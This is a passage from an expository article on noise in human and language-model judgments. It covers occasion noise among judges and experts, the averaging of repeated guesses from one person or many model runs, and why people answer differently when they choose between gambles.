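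The duplicates were at the end of the same booklet, so some magistrates may have remembered the earlier versions, which would make them look more consistent. Anyone who finished the booklet in one sitting was also in much the same mood for both versions, so the figures leave out most day-to-day variation. The cases were hypothetical, so a careless answer had no consequences for a real defendant.

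### How much of the disagreement is within one person?

Repeated cases make it possible to tell how much of the disagreement between two people is lasting and how much is occasion noise.

Take one case with two possible decisions, and suppose that person *i* says yes with probability *pᵢ*. As with the kidney choices, two decisions by that person differ with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). If *p̄* is the average probability across people, two people picked at random differ with probability 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*). Now score yes as 1 and no as 0. The total noise² for the case is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), and the occasion noise² is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Both are half of the corresponding disagreement rate, so:

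occasion noise² / noise² = rate at which people disagree with themselves / rate at which they disagree with each other

The ratio is 0 if everyone has a fixed view and 1 if everyone draws their answers at random from the same distribution. The formula also works with more than two options if all disagreements count equally and people don't remember their first answers.

| Judgment | Gap | Same person differs | Two people differ | Occasion noise as a share of noise² |
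|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint match, easier pairs | 7 months | 8% | 15% | 53% |
| Fingerprint match, difficult pairs | 7 months | 31% | 45% | 69% |
| Breast biopsy, invasive cancer | 9 months or more | 8% | 11% | 73% |
| Breast biopsy, atypia | 9 months or more | 47% | 57% | 82% |
| Software task longer than 8 hours | 1 to 2 months | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| Bail, first study | Same booklet | about 18% | 39–45% | 40–46% |
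| Bail, second study | Same booklet | about 22% | 36–41% | 54–62% |

The bail figures are approximate because Dhami reports the share of magistrates who departed from the most common decision in each case, not the share of pairs of magistrates who disagreed. The software figures come from only seven people.

In most rows, more than half of the noise is within one person. A patient with a diagnosis of atypia who asks a second pathologist is only slightly more likely to get a different diagnosis than if the first pathologist looked again. Ulery and colleagues similarly find that much of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners concerns prints on which individual examiners are also inconsistent with themselves.

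However, yes-or-no answers exaggerate the share of occasion noise, because a small change in judgment near the cutoff can flip the answer and so count as much as a large, lasting difference of opinion. The software consultants gave their estimates in hours, so the share can be calculated both ways. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling an estimate counts the same for short and long tasks, occasion noise makes up about 40% of noise², compared with 65% when the estimates are reduced to whether a task takes more than eight hours. The shares for fingerprints, biopsies and bail would probably also fall if researchers could measure the experts' judgments before the experts sorted them into categories.

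### When the same case never returns

A court decides a case only once, and an appeal usually goes to other judges, with the first decision already on record. Researchers studying real decisions therefore have to compare different cases, which limits what they can learn.

Suppose a judge grants 30% of asylum claims in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, and chance alone determines which claims she hears when. The outcome of at least 10% of the claims must depend on the time of day. The share could be as high as 50%, if there are no claims she would grant at both times. If she grants 30% at both times, the share could be anything from zero to 60%, so a steady grant rate doesn't show that she would decide the same claim the same way. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, credits Fischman with using such bounds to work out how often two judges who never decide the same cases would disagree.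 Fischman argues in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that data of this kind support objective but limited conclusions.

Studies of irrelevant influences on judges give lower bounds on occasion noise, because each measures only one influence. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one. This is a form of occasion noise, since the merits of one claim should not depend on those of another. Loan officers and baseball umpires showed the same pattern. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think that people expect good and bad cases to alternate more than they do, and so grow suspicious of a run of similar decisions.

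The far more famous *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed about 1,100 rulings from Israeli parole hearings. The share in the prisoner's favour started at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end of a session and returned to about 65% after a food break. If the cases had been heard in random order, the outcome for well over half of the prisoners would have depended on when the board heard them.

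But the order was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) learned that the boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the approval rate will fall even if hunger and fatigue have no effect. His simulations suggest that this could explain a good part of the drop. Breaks may still affect parole decisions, but the published figures are not a usable estimate of how much.

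The evidence on temperature is weaker still. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied 207,000 decisions by American immigration judges and estimated that a 10°F increase in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. Spamann (2022) corrected errors in the data, extended the analysis to about three decades, and found an effect close to zero.

Of these three influences, the previous decision has the best evidence, but its effect of 3.3 percentage points explains only about 0.1% of the variance in asylum decisions. Occasion noise could still be large if hundreds of small influences add up, most of which no one has thought to record. Norris mentions adding up every known influence, from upcoming elections to the result of last night's football game, but estimates the total directly instead.

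### What figures for "judicial noise" include

Studies of total noise usually compare different judges. For *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2026), Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett used an exam in Poland in which 232 judicial candidates each sentenced the same offender. The candidates had six and a half hours and a court file of more than 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. These conditions address the common objection that busy judges may not take experiments with invented cases seriously.

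The candidates still disagreed widely. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would choose different types of sentence about 61% of the time. Uhl and Pickett describe sentencing as closer to chance than to justice.

One possible explanation is that the candidates chose sentences at random with those probabilities, in which case 61% would choose a different type of sentence on a second attempt. Another is that they held firm but differing views of what the thief deserved, in which case none would. Each candidate sat the exam only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The exam also included only one offender, so the results can't show whether a severe candidate is severe with everyone or only with this kind of thief.

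Using several cases solves the second problem. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 American federal judges to sentence the same set of defendants on paper. As Norris recounts, they found that judges who were generally harsh or lenient contributed little to the disparity in sentences. Most of the disparity was therefore either stable pattern noise or occasion noise, but we cannot tell which, because each judge sentenced each defendant only once.

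Real appeal courts provide similar evidence when several judges vote on the same case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes Henrik Sigstad's analysis of more than 2,900 such cases, from courts including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals. The judges consider the same facts, but each votes only once. Norris adds that judges on a panel influence one another and often value unanimity, which makes their votes hard to interpret.

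Norris's own data come from Canada's Federal Court, which reviews the claims of people whom the immigration board has refused refugee status. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. Claimants who pass this stage get a full hearing, usually before a different judge, and the assignment of judges is close to random. In simplified form, Norris assumes that a judge approves a claimant when

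*r* > *γ* + *ε*

Here *r* is the strength of the case, *γ* is the judge's usual threshold and *ε* is an error specific to that judge and that claimant. A lenient judge has a low *γ*, while an inconsistent judge has an *ε* that varies widely from claimant to claimant.

Norris uses the second judge's decisions to assess the first judge's accuracy. Suppose two first-stage judges each let through 12% of claimants, but those chosen by one succeed more often at the full hearing. That judge must be better at picking out strong cases, so her errors must be smaller. Norris estimates by this method that two equally lenient judges would disagree on 13.2% of claimants.

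Judges approve few claimants at this stage, which keeps that figure low. Norris also estimates that an equally lenient colleague would reject 57.6% of the claimants whom an average judge approves. Together, the two figures imply an approval rate of about 11.5%. If judges approved that share by lottery, they would disagree on about 20% of claimants, so the estimated disagreement rate between equally lenient judges is closer to the lottery rate than to zero.

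Because Norris compares judges who are equally lenient, level noise does not affect the 13.2%. But *ε* includes both stable pattern noise, such as a judge's lasting distrust of a certain kind of testimony, and occasion noise, such as the effect of skimming a file before a holiday. No judge decides on the same claimant twice, so the data cannot separate the two kinds of noise.

Norris finds suggestive evidence that the errors come from misreading individual cases rather than from differences in ideology or legal interpretation. Judges in their first five years are less consistent when their workload is heavy, which points to some occasion noise, since a judge's views on refugees presumably don't change with her caseload. Consistency also improves with experience, especially in the first year. This is weaker evidence of occasion noise, because new judges may simply be learning to apply the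 same standards as their colleagues, as Dhami's magistrates may have done.

So the court records do not show how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, but they do set an upper limit. On average, people disagree with themselves no more often than they disagree with each other, so if Norris's estimate is right, these judges would reverse themselves on at most about 13% of claimants. If the shares in the table above applied to these judges, the figure would be between 5 and 11%, but this is a guess based on other professions and on cases that researchers chose for a test.

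A court could measure how consistent a judge is with herself instead of guessing. First-stage decisions in Canada come before any full hearing, so the court could give a judge one of her old files again, with the names changed, among the week's new ones. Her second decision would not need to affect the claimant.

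## What does averaging several guesses from one person, or one model, show?

Averaging several guesses from one person usually gives a slightly better answer than a single guess, but it reduces only the error that varies from guess to guess. In the largest human study, the average of infinitely many guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.5 people. Averaging many runs of a language model has the same limit, and it often fails when the model leans towards a wrong answer.

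Several estimates of the same quantity from one person or model are called an inner crowd. These estimates are about facts, unlike the moral dilemmas and the kidney choices, so researchers can measure lasting error as well as noise.

### Why a second guess can help

Suppose the right answer is 50, and someone guesses 40 on Monday and 56 on Thursday. The average is 48, which is closer than either guess. For any two guesses with errors *e₁* and *e₂*:

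((*e₁* + *e₂*)/2)² = (*e₁*² + *e₂*²)/2 − (*e₁* − *e₂*)²/4

When two guesses differ, the squared error of their average is smaller than the average of their squared errors by a quarter of the squared difference between the guesses. Someone who guesses 40 both times therefore gains nothing by averaging.

Arithmetic guarantees that much, but it doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the first guess. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) point out in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* that if the right answer is 50 and the first guess is 45, the average is an improvement only if the second guess falls between 45 and 65. Researchers therefore usually test whether, across many people, averages are more accurate than both first guesses and second guesses.

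Vul and Pashler (2008) ran this test with eight questions about percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. After the first guesses, they unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian psychology students, after publicly registering their plan. They also list results from Hourihan and Benjamin (2010), who tested only immediate second guesses.

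| Study | Gap | Squared error, first guess | Squared error, second guess | Squared error, average | Noise as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 638 | 508 | 30% |
| Vul and Pashler | 3 weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 45% |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 615 | 541 | 20% |
| Steegen and colleagues | 3 weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 31% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | None | 502 | 565 | 484 | 19% |

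The average has a lower mean squared error than single guesses in every row. The last column is calculated from the size of that drop. If each guess contains lasting error plus independent noise, averaging two guesses halves the noise² and leaves the lasting error unchanged, so the noise² is twice the drop in squared error. In the top row, the mean squared error is 596.5 for single guesses and 508 for the average, so the noise² is 177, or 30% of the squared error of a single guess.

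According to Steegen and colleagues, the evidence that a delay helps is mixed. Averaging reduced the squared error relative to the first guess by 50 with a delay and 48 without one, and relative to the second guess by 121 with a delay and 73 without. Combining the two comparisons seems fairer because together they show how far apart the guesses were. In both studies, guesses made three weeks apart differed more than those made without a delay. But in the replication, the delayed group answered online while the other group answered in a laboratory, and the delayed group's first guesses were more accurate, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

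The noise figures also depend on the instructions. Participants had to give a different answer the second time, even if they would have repeated the first. Second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in every row, whereas two random draws from the same mind should be equally accurate on average. Some of the apparent noise probably comes from people moving away from an answer they still thought was best.

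### How many people is one person worth?

Much more data came from a contest at the Dutch chain Holland Casino that was not run for research. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess how many objects were in a transparent container, for a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed all 1.2 million guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

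Some guesses were wildly high, so van Dolder and van den Assem worked with the logarithm of each guess divided by the true number. On that scale, guessing double is as bad as guessing half. They split the error into three parts:

error of a guess = *μ* + *u* + *v*

Here *μ* is the bias everyone shares, such as a general tendency to underestimate how tightly small objects pack. Idiosyncratic bias, *u*, is the part of a judge's error that stays the same on every occasion but differs between judges. Random noise, *v*, changes with every guess. Idiosyncratic bias has variance *τ*² across people, and noise has variance *σ*². In the terms used for judges, *σ*² is occasion noise², and *τ*² is level noise² plus stable pattern noise².

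If one person makes *t* guesses, their average has an expected squared error of

*μ*² + *τ*² + *σ*²/*t*

If *T* different people make one guess each, the average has

*μ*² + (*τ*² + *σ*²)/*T*

As one person keeps guessing, *σ*²/*t* shrinks to nothing and the error settles at *μ*² + *τ*². To find how many people would do equally well, set the two errors equal. The shared bias cancels, because neither kind of averaging reduces it, which leaves (*τ*² + *σ*²)/*T* = *τ*², or

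*T* = 1 + *σ*²/*τ*²

In the casino data, *T* was between 1.46 and 1.57, depending on the year and on how many guesses each person had made. The variance of idiosyncratic bias was therefore about twice that of the noise. By this estimate, the average of a thousand guesses from one person should be less accurate than the average of single guesses from two people.

Those figures come from averaging each person's guesses in random order. In the original order, averaging unlimited guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging across 1.59 to 2.06 people, because later guesses were better. Players may have improved with practice, and they could have consulted one another. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* examines a technique for breaking a hard estimate into easier ones. Even in that study, asking someone else worked better than asking oneself again.

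### Guesses close together share their errors

Casino players could enter up to five guesses at once or come back on another day. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at the same time and about 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true number about 15% of the time when simultaneous and over 25% of the time when several weeks apart.

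These two correlations allow a rough estimate of how much noise an immediate retest misses. If we leave out the shared bias and set the total variance, *τ*² + *σ*², to 1, the correlation between two guesses equals the variance they have in common. If only idiosyncratic bias still connects the guesses after several weeks, *τ*² is 0.5 and *σ*² is the remaining 0.5. Simultaneous guesses have 0.8 in common, so the 0.3 beyond idiosyncratic bias must be noise that affected both guesses, such as a poor view of the container that day. That is 60% of the noise variance, so an immediate retest reveals only the other 40%.

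This calculation assumes that the total variance is the same at every gap, and that players who came back weeks later resemble those who entered several guesses at once. Players chose their own timing, so neither is certain. It also assumes that nobody remembered an earlier guess after several weeks. If some did, idiosyncratic bias accounts for less than 0.5. If it were 0.4, simultaneous guesses would share 67% of their noise, and an immediate retest would reveal only 33%.

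Learning would push the estimate the other way. If players picked up better methods between visits, part of the fall in correlation reflects real changes of mind. Also, a player hoping for the prize has no reason to enter the same number twice when making simultaneous guesses. Deliberately spreading guesses lowers their correlation, so people who simply answered the same question twice in a row might reveal even less than 40% of their noise.

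Van Dolder and van den Assem also estimated that the shared noise halves about every eight days. Starting from 60%, about 33% of the noise would be shared after a week and about 10% after three weeks. With unlimited time between guesses, averaging endless guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.75 to 1.99 people. Occasion noise would then make up 43 to 50% of noise², compared with about 40% for the software consultants, who also gave numerical estimates at least a month apart.

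If the magistrates' errors in Dhami's study persisted as strongly as the casino players' errors did, her single-booklet figures would leave out more than half of the magistrates' occasion noise. But errors may well persist to a different degree in bail decisions than in guesses about jars of pearls.

Hourihan and Benjamin found that people with lower memory spans gained more from averaging two guesses. This fits the idea that when people keep less in mind, their second guess depends less on their first. But the researchers did not manipulate memory span, so some other difference between the people could explain the result.

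### Not every second guess is a fresh attempt

The calculations so far treat each guess as a new draw from the same distribution. People may instead start from their first guess and decide which way to move. Gaertig and Simmons illustrate the difference with someone whose guesses vary around the right answer of 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and whose first guess is 62%. If she draws again from the same distribution, the average of her two guesses has a 64% chance of being closer to the right answer than her first guess. If she picks a new number at random around 62%, the chance is 44%, and averaging tends to hurt.

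Nine experiments tested this with 8,465 people, who estimated quantities such as the share of survey respondents who preferred politics to sports. Before making a second guess, some participants had to say whether their first had been too high or too low. This made their second guess more likely to be further towards an extreme. For most questions, where the right answer was moderate, averaging the two guesses then helped less, and sometimes reduced accuracy. It helped more when the right answer was extreme. Changing the procedure can therefore affect how noisy the same people seem.

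Training also affects whether averaging one person's guesses helps. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people saw between 50 and 100 stars on a screen for two seconds and estimated how many there were. Each person estimated each number ten times, with the stars in different places. In one experiment, participants had no practice, and averaging their own guesses helped. In another, participants first had 12 practice rounds with the right answers, which made the squared error of their first guesses about five times smaller. Averaging their own guesses then no longer helped detectably, although averaging across people still did.

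The published estimates imply that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging one guess each from about 2.2 people without training, and about 1.3 people with it. Training reduced everyone's error considerably, but it reduced the noise in each person's guesses proportionally more than the differences between people.

The experienced software consultants often gave very different estimates for the same job, although Fiechter and Kornell suggest that experts give nearly the same answer every time. Their suggestion may be true of people who have just had immediate feedback on a simple task. Software projects provide much slower feedback, and each one is different.

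### Averaging runs of a language model

Separate runs come closer to the ideal of independent guesses than anything a person can produce, because no run contains a memory of the others. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the squared error of an average of *m* model samples as

bias² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*m*

Here *V* is the variance of a sample's error around the average bias, and *γ* is the correlation between the errors of two samples. This is the human formula in different symbols, with *V* standing for *τ*² + *σ*² and *γV* for *τ*². For repeated runs of one unchanged model on one prompt, *γ* is zero and all the lasting error is bias. *γ* rises above zero when samples share something that could have been different, such as a wording the experimenter picked at random.

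Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They compared the median of up to 30 sampled answers with the answer the model gave when it always picked the top-scoring token. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was off by an average of 49% of the true value, and the top-token answer by 655%. For GPT-4, the figures were 100% and 104%, so taking the median hardly helped.

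The method of averaging made a large difference. The mean of Llama's answers missed by 312%, because one absurd estimate can shift a mean a lot but barely moves a median. The median across people missed by 57%, slightly more than Llama's median. But the human median combines answers from many people, while Llama's combines runs of one model, so this does not compare one person with one model.

In the same study, the models predicted Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in 2024, before they could have learned the results. The median was again the most accurate method, but the forecasts still favoured the Democrats overall, a bias that more runs could not remove.

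Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran three newer models 30 times each on eight estimates. They report the spread of the runs and the error of their average, which is enough to calculate what share of the squared error is sampling noise:

| Estimate | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 55% | 75% | 91% |
| Cost of rebuilding the New York subway | 69% | 90% | 20% |
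| Restaurant spending per person | 62% | 99% | 46% |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 69% | 94% | 42% |
| Units of blood donated per day | 85% | about 100% | 47% |
| Google's share price in 2024 | 46% | 57% | 22% |
| Amazon's share price in 2024 | 42% | 16% | 2% |
| Disney+ subscribers at the end of 2024 | 83% | about 100% | 99% |

The share-price and subscriber questions gave earlier figures without naming the company, so that the models could not recall the answer. Claude's 30 estimates of Amazon's price were close together and about $42 too low on average, so averaging them did not help. Gemini's estimates of daily blood donations varied widely, but their average was only 1% off.

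Brenne and Meske report smaller gains than this table might suggest, because they measure absolute error instead of squared error. If every run is too low, the absolute error of the average equals the average absolute error of the runs. Averaging reduces absolute error only when runs fall on both sides of the right answer.

Across the eight tasks, noise makes up an average of 64% of the squared error for GPT-5, 79% for Gemini and 46% for Claude. The human figures in the earlier table were 19 to 45%, and the first two guesses of casino players give 25 to 31%. So noise seems to make up more of the error in these models than in people. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks differ and the casino figures use logarithms, which shrink the effect of extreme guesses. A few enormous estimates of the subway's cost account for much of Gemini's noise on that question.

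Treating the three models like three people also gives an estimate of *σ*²/*τ*². In the casino data this ratio was about 0.5, rising to nearly 1 with long delays. For the models it was at least 1 on every task and about 5 or more on five of the eight. Averaging endless runs of one model would therefore be as good as averaging one run each from at least two models, and often many more. With only three models, these ratios are very uncertain.

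A high ratio can mean that each model is noisy or that the models resemble one another, and both seem to be true here. The average estimates of Google's share price were $138, $134 and $140, all below the real figure of $163. Consulting a second person adds a different set of personal biases to average out, but a second model may make much the same error as the first.

When Brenne and Meske pooled all three models, the errors on the two share prices were lower than for any model alone, but they used a new batch of runs for the pool. Pooling the averages from the original runs would have given errors of about $25 and $39, compared with $18 and $28 in the new batch. Some of the apparent benefit of pooling may therefore come from a change in the models or their settings between batches.

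### When most runs favour the wrong answer

For a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is the equivalent of averaging. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in each run, the majority of 25 runs will be right about 85% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right about 15% of the time. Voting reduces noise but keeps the model's leaning toward one answer, so it improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

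Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting over 25 runs of the same model, using five open models on general knowledge, common sense, expert-level questions and forecasts. Voting gave no consistent improvement over a single run. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 74% to 80%, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 80%. On the expert questions, where every model was right less than 30% of the time, the change ranged from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 3. There were only 35 expert questions, so these differences could be due to chance.

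They attribute the failure to correlated errors, both between models and between samples from one model. Samples from one model on the same question are independent draws, but they share the model's leaning on that question. Their errors are therefore correlated across many questions, much as a casino player's guesses still correlate at 0.5 after several weeks.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. They take this as a sign that sampling adds little real variety, but the low figure is also compatible with a lot of sampling noise, because the most common answer across 25 runs can be very stable even when single runs are not. If a model picks one of two answers 70% of the time, two single runs disagree 42% of the time, while the majority answers from two sets of 25 runs disagree only about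 3% of the time.

Their evidence that different models share errors is stronger. On 53% of the mathematics problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Some pairs of models also agreed more often than chance when choosing A, B, C or D after reading a random string of characters, a task with no right answer.

Repeated runs are most useful when the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but not every time. This was the case for much of the mathematics. On one set of 128 problems, the most common of 200 answers was correct for 74 to 96% of problems, depending on the model. When there are many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if it appears in less than half the runs, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

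The results for forecasting are less clear. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that no voting method beat chance on 100 questions about events after the models' training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* also stresses the importance of weakly correlated errors, since widely spread estimates can still miss in the same direction.

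### Several estimates in one reply

A method that uses less compute is to ask a model for several estimates at once. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates in a separate run, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

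When a model gives five estimates in one response, it writes each with the previous ones already in its text, so the estimates are not independent. They are more like five guesses that a casino player enters at once than like five separate runs of the model. The spread between them may reflect how uncertain the model is, but it does not measure sampling noise.

Of 45 planned tests on five models, 11 confirmed an effect on accuracy, with improvements in some and declines in others. In one task, the models read about a situation, learned what had happened next, and then gave the probability of that outcome, which should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error by about 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because no estimate can exceed 100%, any spread pulls the average down, which could explain an increase in error but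 not Claude's improvement.

In a later experiment, Jhang tested the effects of asking a model for weights and of using them in the calculation separately. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same replies changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Nearly all of the effect came from the change to the prompt, so a difference between one estimate and an average of five can also come mostly from the prompt rather than from averaging.

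## Why does the same person answer differently on different occasions?

Most of the variation seems to arise while people are working out an answer, not in their senses or in the act of responding. One theory is that people answer by drawing a few samples from the possibilities they find plausible, much as a language model draws tokens. The likeness is limited because a person's successive answers depend on one another. Some of the apparent randomness probably comes from unmeasured causes, such as mood.

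### Where the noise enters

Sanborn and colleagues divide the noise inside a person into three kinds. Sensory noise enters before the important thinking, as when a fingerprint examiner sees a blurred mark slightly differently on a second look. Response noise enters after that thinking. For example, a magistrate may tick the wrong box after deciding on bail, or the value she has put on each option may shift slightly just before she compares them. Computational noise arises between these two stages, while she is weighing the evidence.

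A single wrong answer looks the same whichever kind caused it. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, therefore designed a task in which each kind affects the answers differently. Participants saw a series of 2 to 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three a second. Each series came from one of two decks. One deck's cards tended to tilt left and the other's right, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence. At the end of the series, participants named the deck.

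The best strategy is to convert each card into a quantity of evidence and add up the quantities. Sensory and computational noise enter with every card, while response noise enters once, at the end. After *n* cards, the noise in the total is therefore roughly:

noise² = *n* × (sensory noise² + computational noise²) + response noise²

In the experiment, noise² grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so response noise could not be the main source. Sensory noise could explain the growth only if people needed a difference of about 20° to tell two tilts apart. In a second experiment, a tone sometimes signaled that participants should judge only the last card, and they then needed a difference of only 2.4°. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted sensory, response and computational noise together, computational noise accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in the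 other.

But errors in computation can be consistent as well as random. Someone who always gives too much weight to the last few cards will make the same mistakes if the same series comes up again, while someone whose mental addition is imprecise will often make different ones. In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues showed 18 people each series twice without telling them, and nobody reported noticing. Consistent biases explained 33% of the departure from ideal performance with two decks and 37% with three, and the rest was random.

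Practice and fatigue were not responsible for the inconsistency, because accuracy neither rose nor fell during the sessions. The analysis also allowed for occasional lapses of attention. The split between bias and noise was about the same for repeats close together and far apart, whereas a slow drift in strategy would have made distant repeats less consistent.

The balance between sensory and computational noise varies with the task. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg later found a similar amount of computational noise when people searched a picture for a target, but sensory noise mattered more when people saw the picture only briefly. They also stress that imprecise thinking differs from using the wrong method, since people can apply either a good method or a crude rule of thumb imprecisely. Nobody can make the same calculation for the kidney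 decisions, because those have no known correct answers.

### Choosing between gambles

Choices about gambles are closer to moral choices because they depend on what a person prefers. Participants read the amounts and probabilities as numbers, so sensory noise is close to zero.

Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes a classic 1949 experiment in which the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee offered bets to ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen. Each bet showed a hand of poker dice. Participants who took the bet rolled five dice, winning a stated sum if they beat the hand and losing five cents if they didn't. Mosteller and Nogee were testing an economic theory that assumed fixed preferences, which implied that each person would refuse every bet below a certain prize and accept every bet above it.

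*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, the share of bets a person accepted rose smoothly with the prize, in an S-shaped curve. People produce very similar curves when they judge which of two sounds is louder. Mosteller and Nogee defined a person as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. One student was so erratic that they could not draw a curve for him.

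The 25% reversal rate for gambles with similar average payoffs also comes from the review by Rieskamp and colleagues. Reversals were rarer in a study by Hey, in which 53 people made the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. They reversed 11% of choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two, and only one person made identical choices in all of the last three sessions. Individual reversal rates ranged from 1% to 21%. The average was probably lower than 25% because Hey's gambles included easier choices.

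People tend to become more cautious as they repeat such choices, so some reversals reflect this trend rather than noise. Sanborn and colleagues cite an analysis that allowed for the trend and still found that more than 14% of repeated choices were inconsistent.

Practice may make people more consistent without bringing them closer to what they want. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave 155 people 50 pairs of gambles four times in one session. Repeated choices disagreed 19% of the time, excluding the few pairs with an obviously better option. Consistency rose over the session, as it should if people make fewer errors and settle on their true preferences. But their choices came no closer to the gambles with the higher average payoff, or to those that standard economic theory would recommend for a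 cautious person. Instead, people increasingly followed simple rules of thumb.

### Why a slip of the hand is not enough

The simplest explanation of the reversals is that people know which gamble they prefer but sometimes press the wrong key. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, so a person would have to slip on about 15% of her answers to produce a reversal rate of 25%. She should then reverse just as often when one gamble is clearly better.

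Sanborn and colleagues give an example of such a pair:

| | Chance of £30 | Chance of £10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 15% | 10% | £5.50 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 15% | £4.50 |

Gamble 1 dominates Gamble 2 because it offers the same chance of winning something and a better chance of winning the larger prize. On pairs like this, people were inconsistent only 2.4% of the time in one experiment and 5.5% in another. Those rates imply slips on about 1% and 3% of answers, which leaves more than three-quarters of the 25% inconsistency rate unexplained.

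A random error in the value a person puts on each gamble might be a better explanation, but Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, found that a model with an error of fixed size predicts more choices of dominated gambles than people make. Such an error would make people reverse themselves often on close calls and rarely on clear ones. If people valued gambles by their average payoff, they would reverse themselves as often on the two gambles above as on a choice between a certain £4.50 and a 55% chance of £10, because the options in each pair differ by £1 on average. A model with a constant rate of slips also generally did poorly in the study.

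The third model they tested moves the randomness into the preferences themselves. Suppose £30 is worth 1 to someone, nothing is worth 0, and £10 is worth *x*, which is higher when she is feeling more cautious. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.15 + 0.10*x* and Gamble 2 is worth 0.10 + 0.15*x*, so:

value of Gamble 1 − value of Gamble 2 = 0.05(1 − *x*)

Because *x* is always below 1, she picks Gamble 1 every time, however much her caution varies. If she instead has to choose between a certain £10 and a 50% chance of £30, she takes the £10 only when *x* is above 0.5. Her answer will therefore keep changing if *x* moves between 0.4 and 0.6 from one occasion to the next. Sanborn and colleagues count this variation in *x* as computational noise because it affects how she turns amounts of money into values.

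Varying preferences alone cannot explain the few dominated choices people do make. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (1998) found that the best-fitting model combined varying preferences with occasional slips, which became rarer with experience. The same combination would suit the kidney studies, where people almost never changed their answers when one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature.

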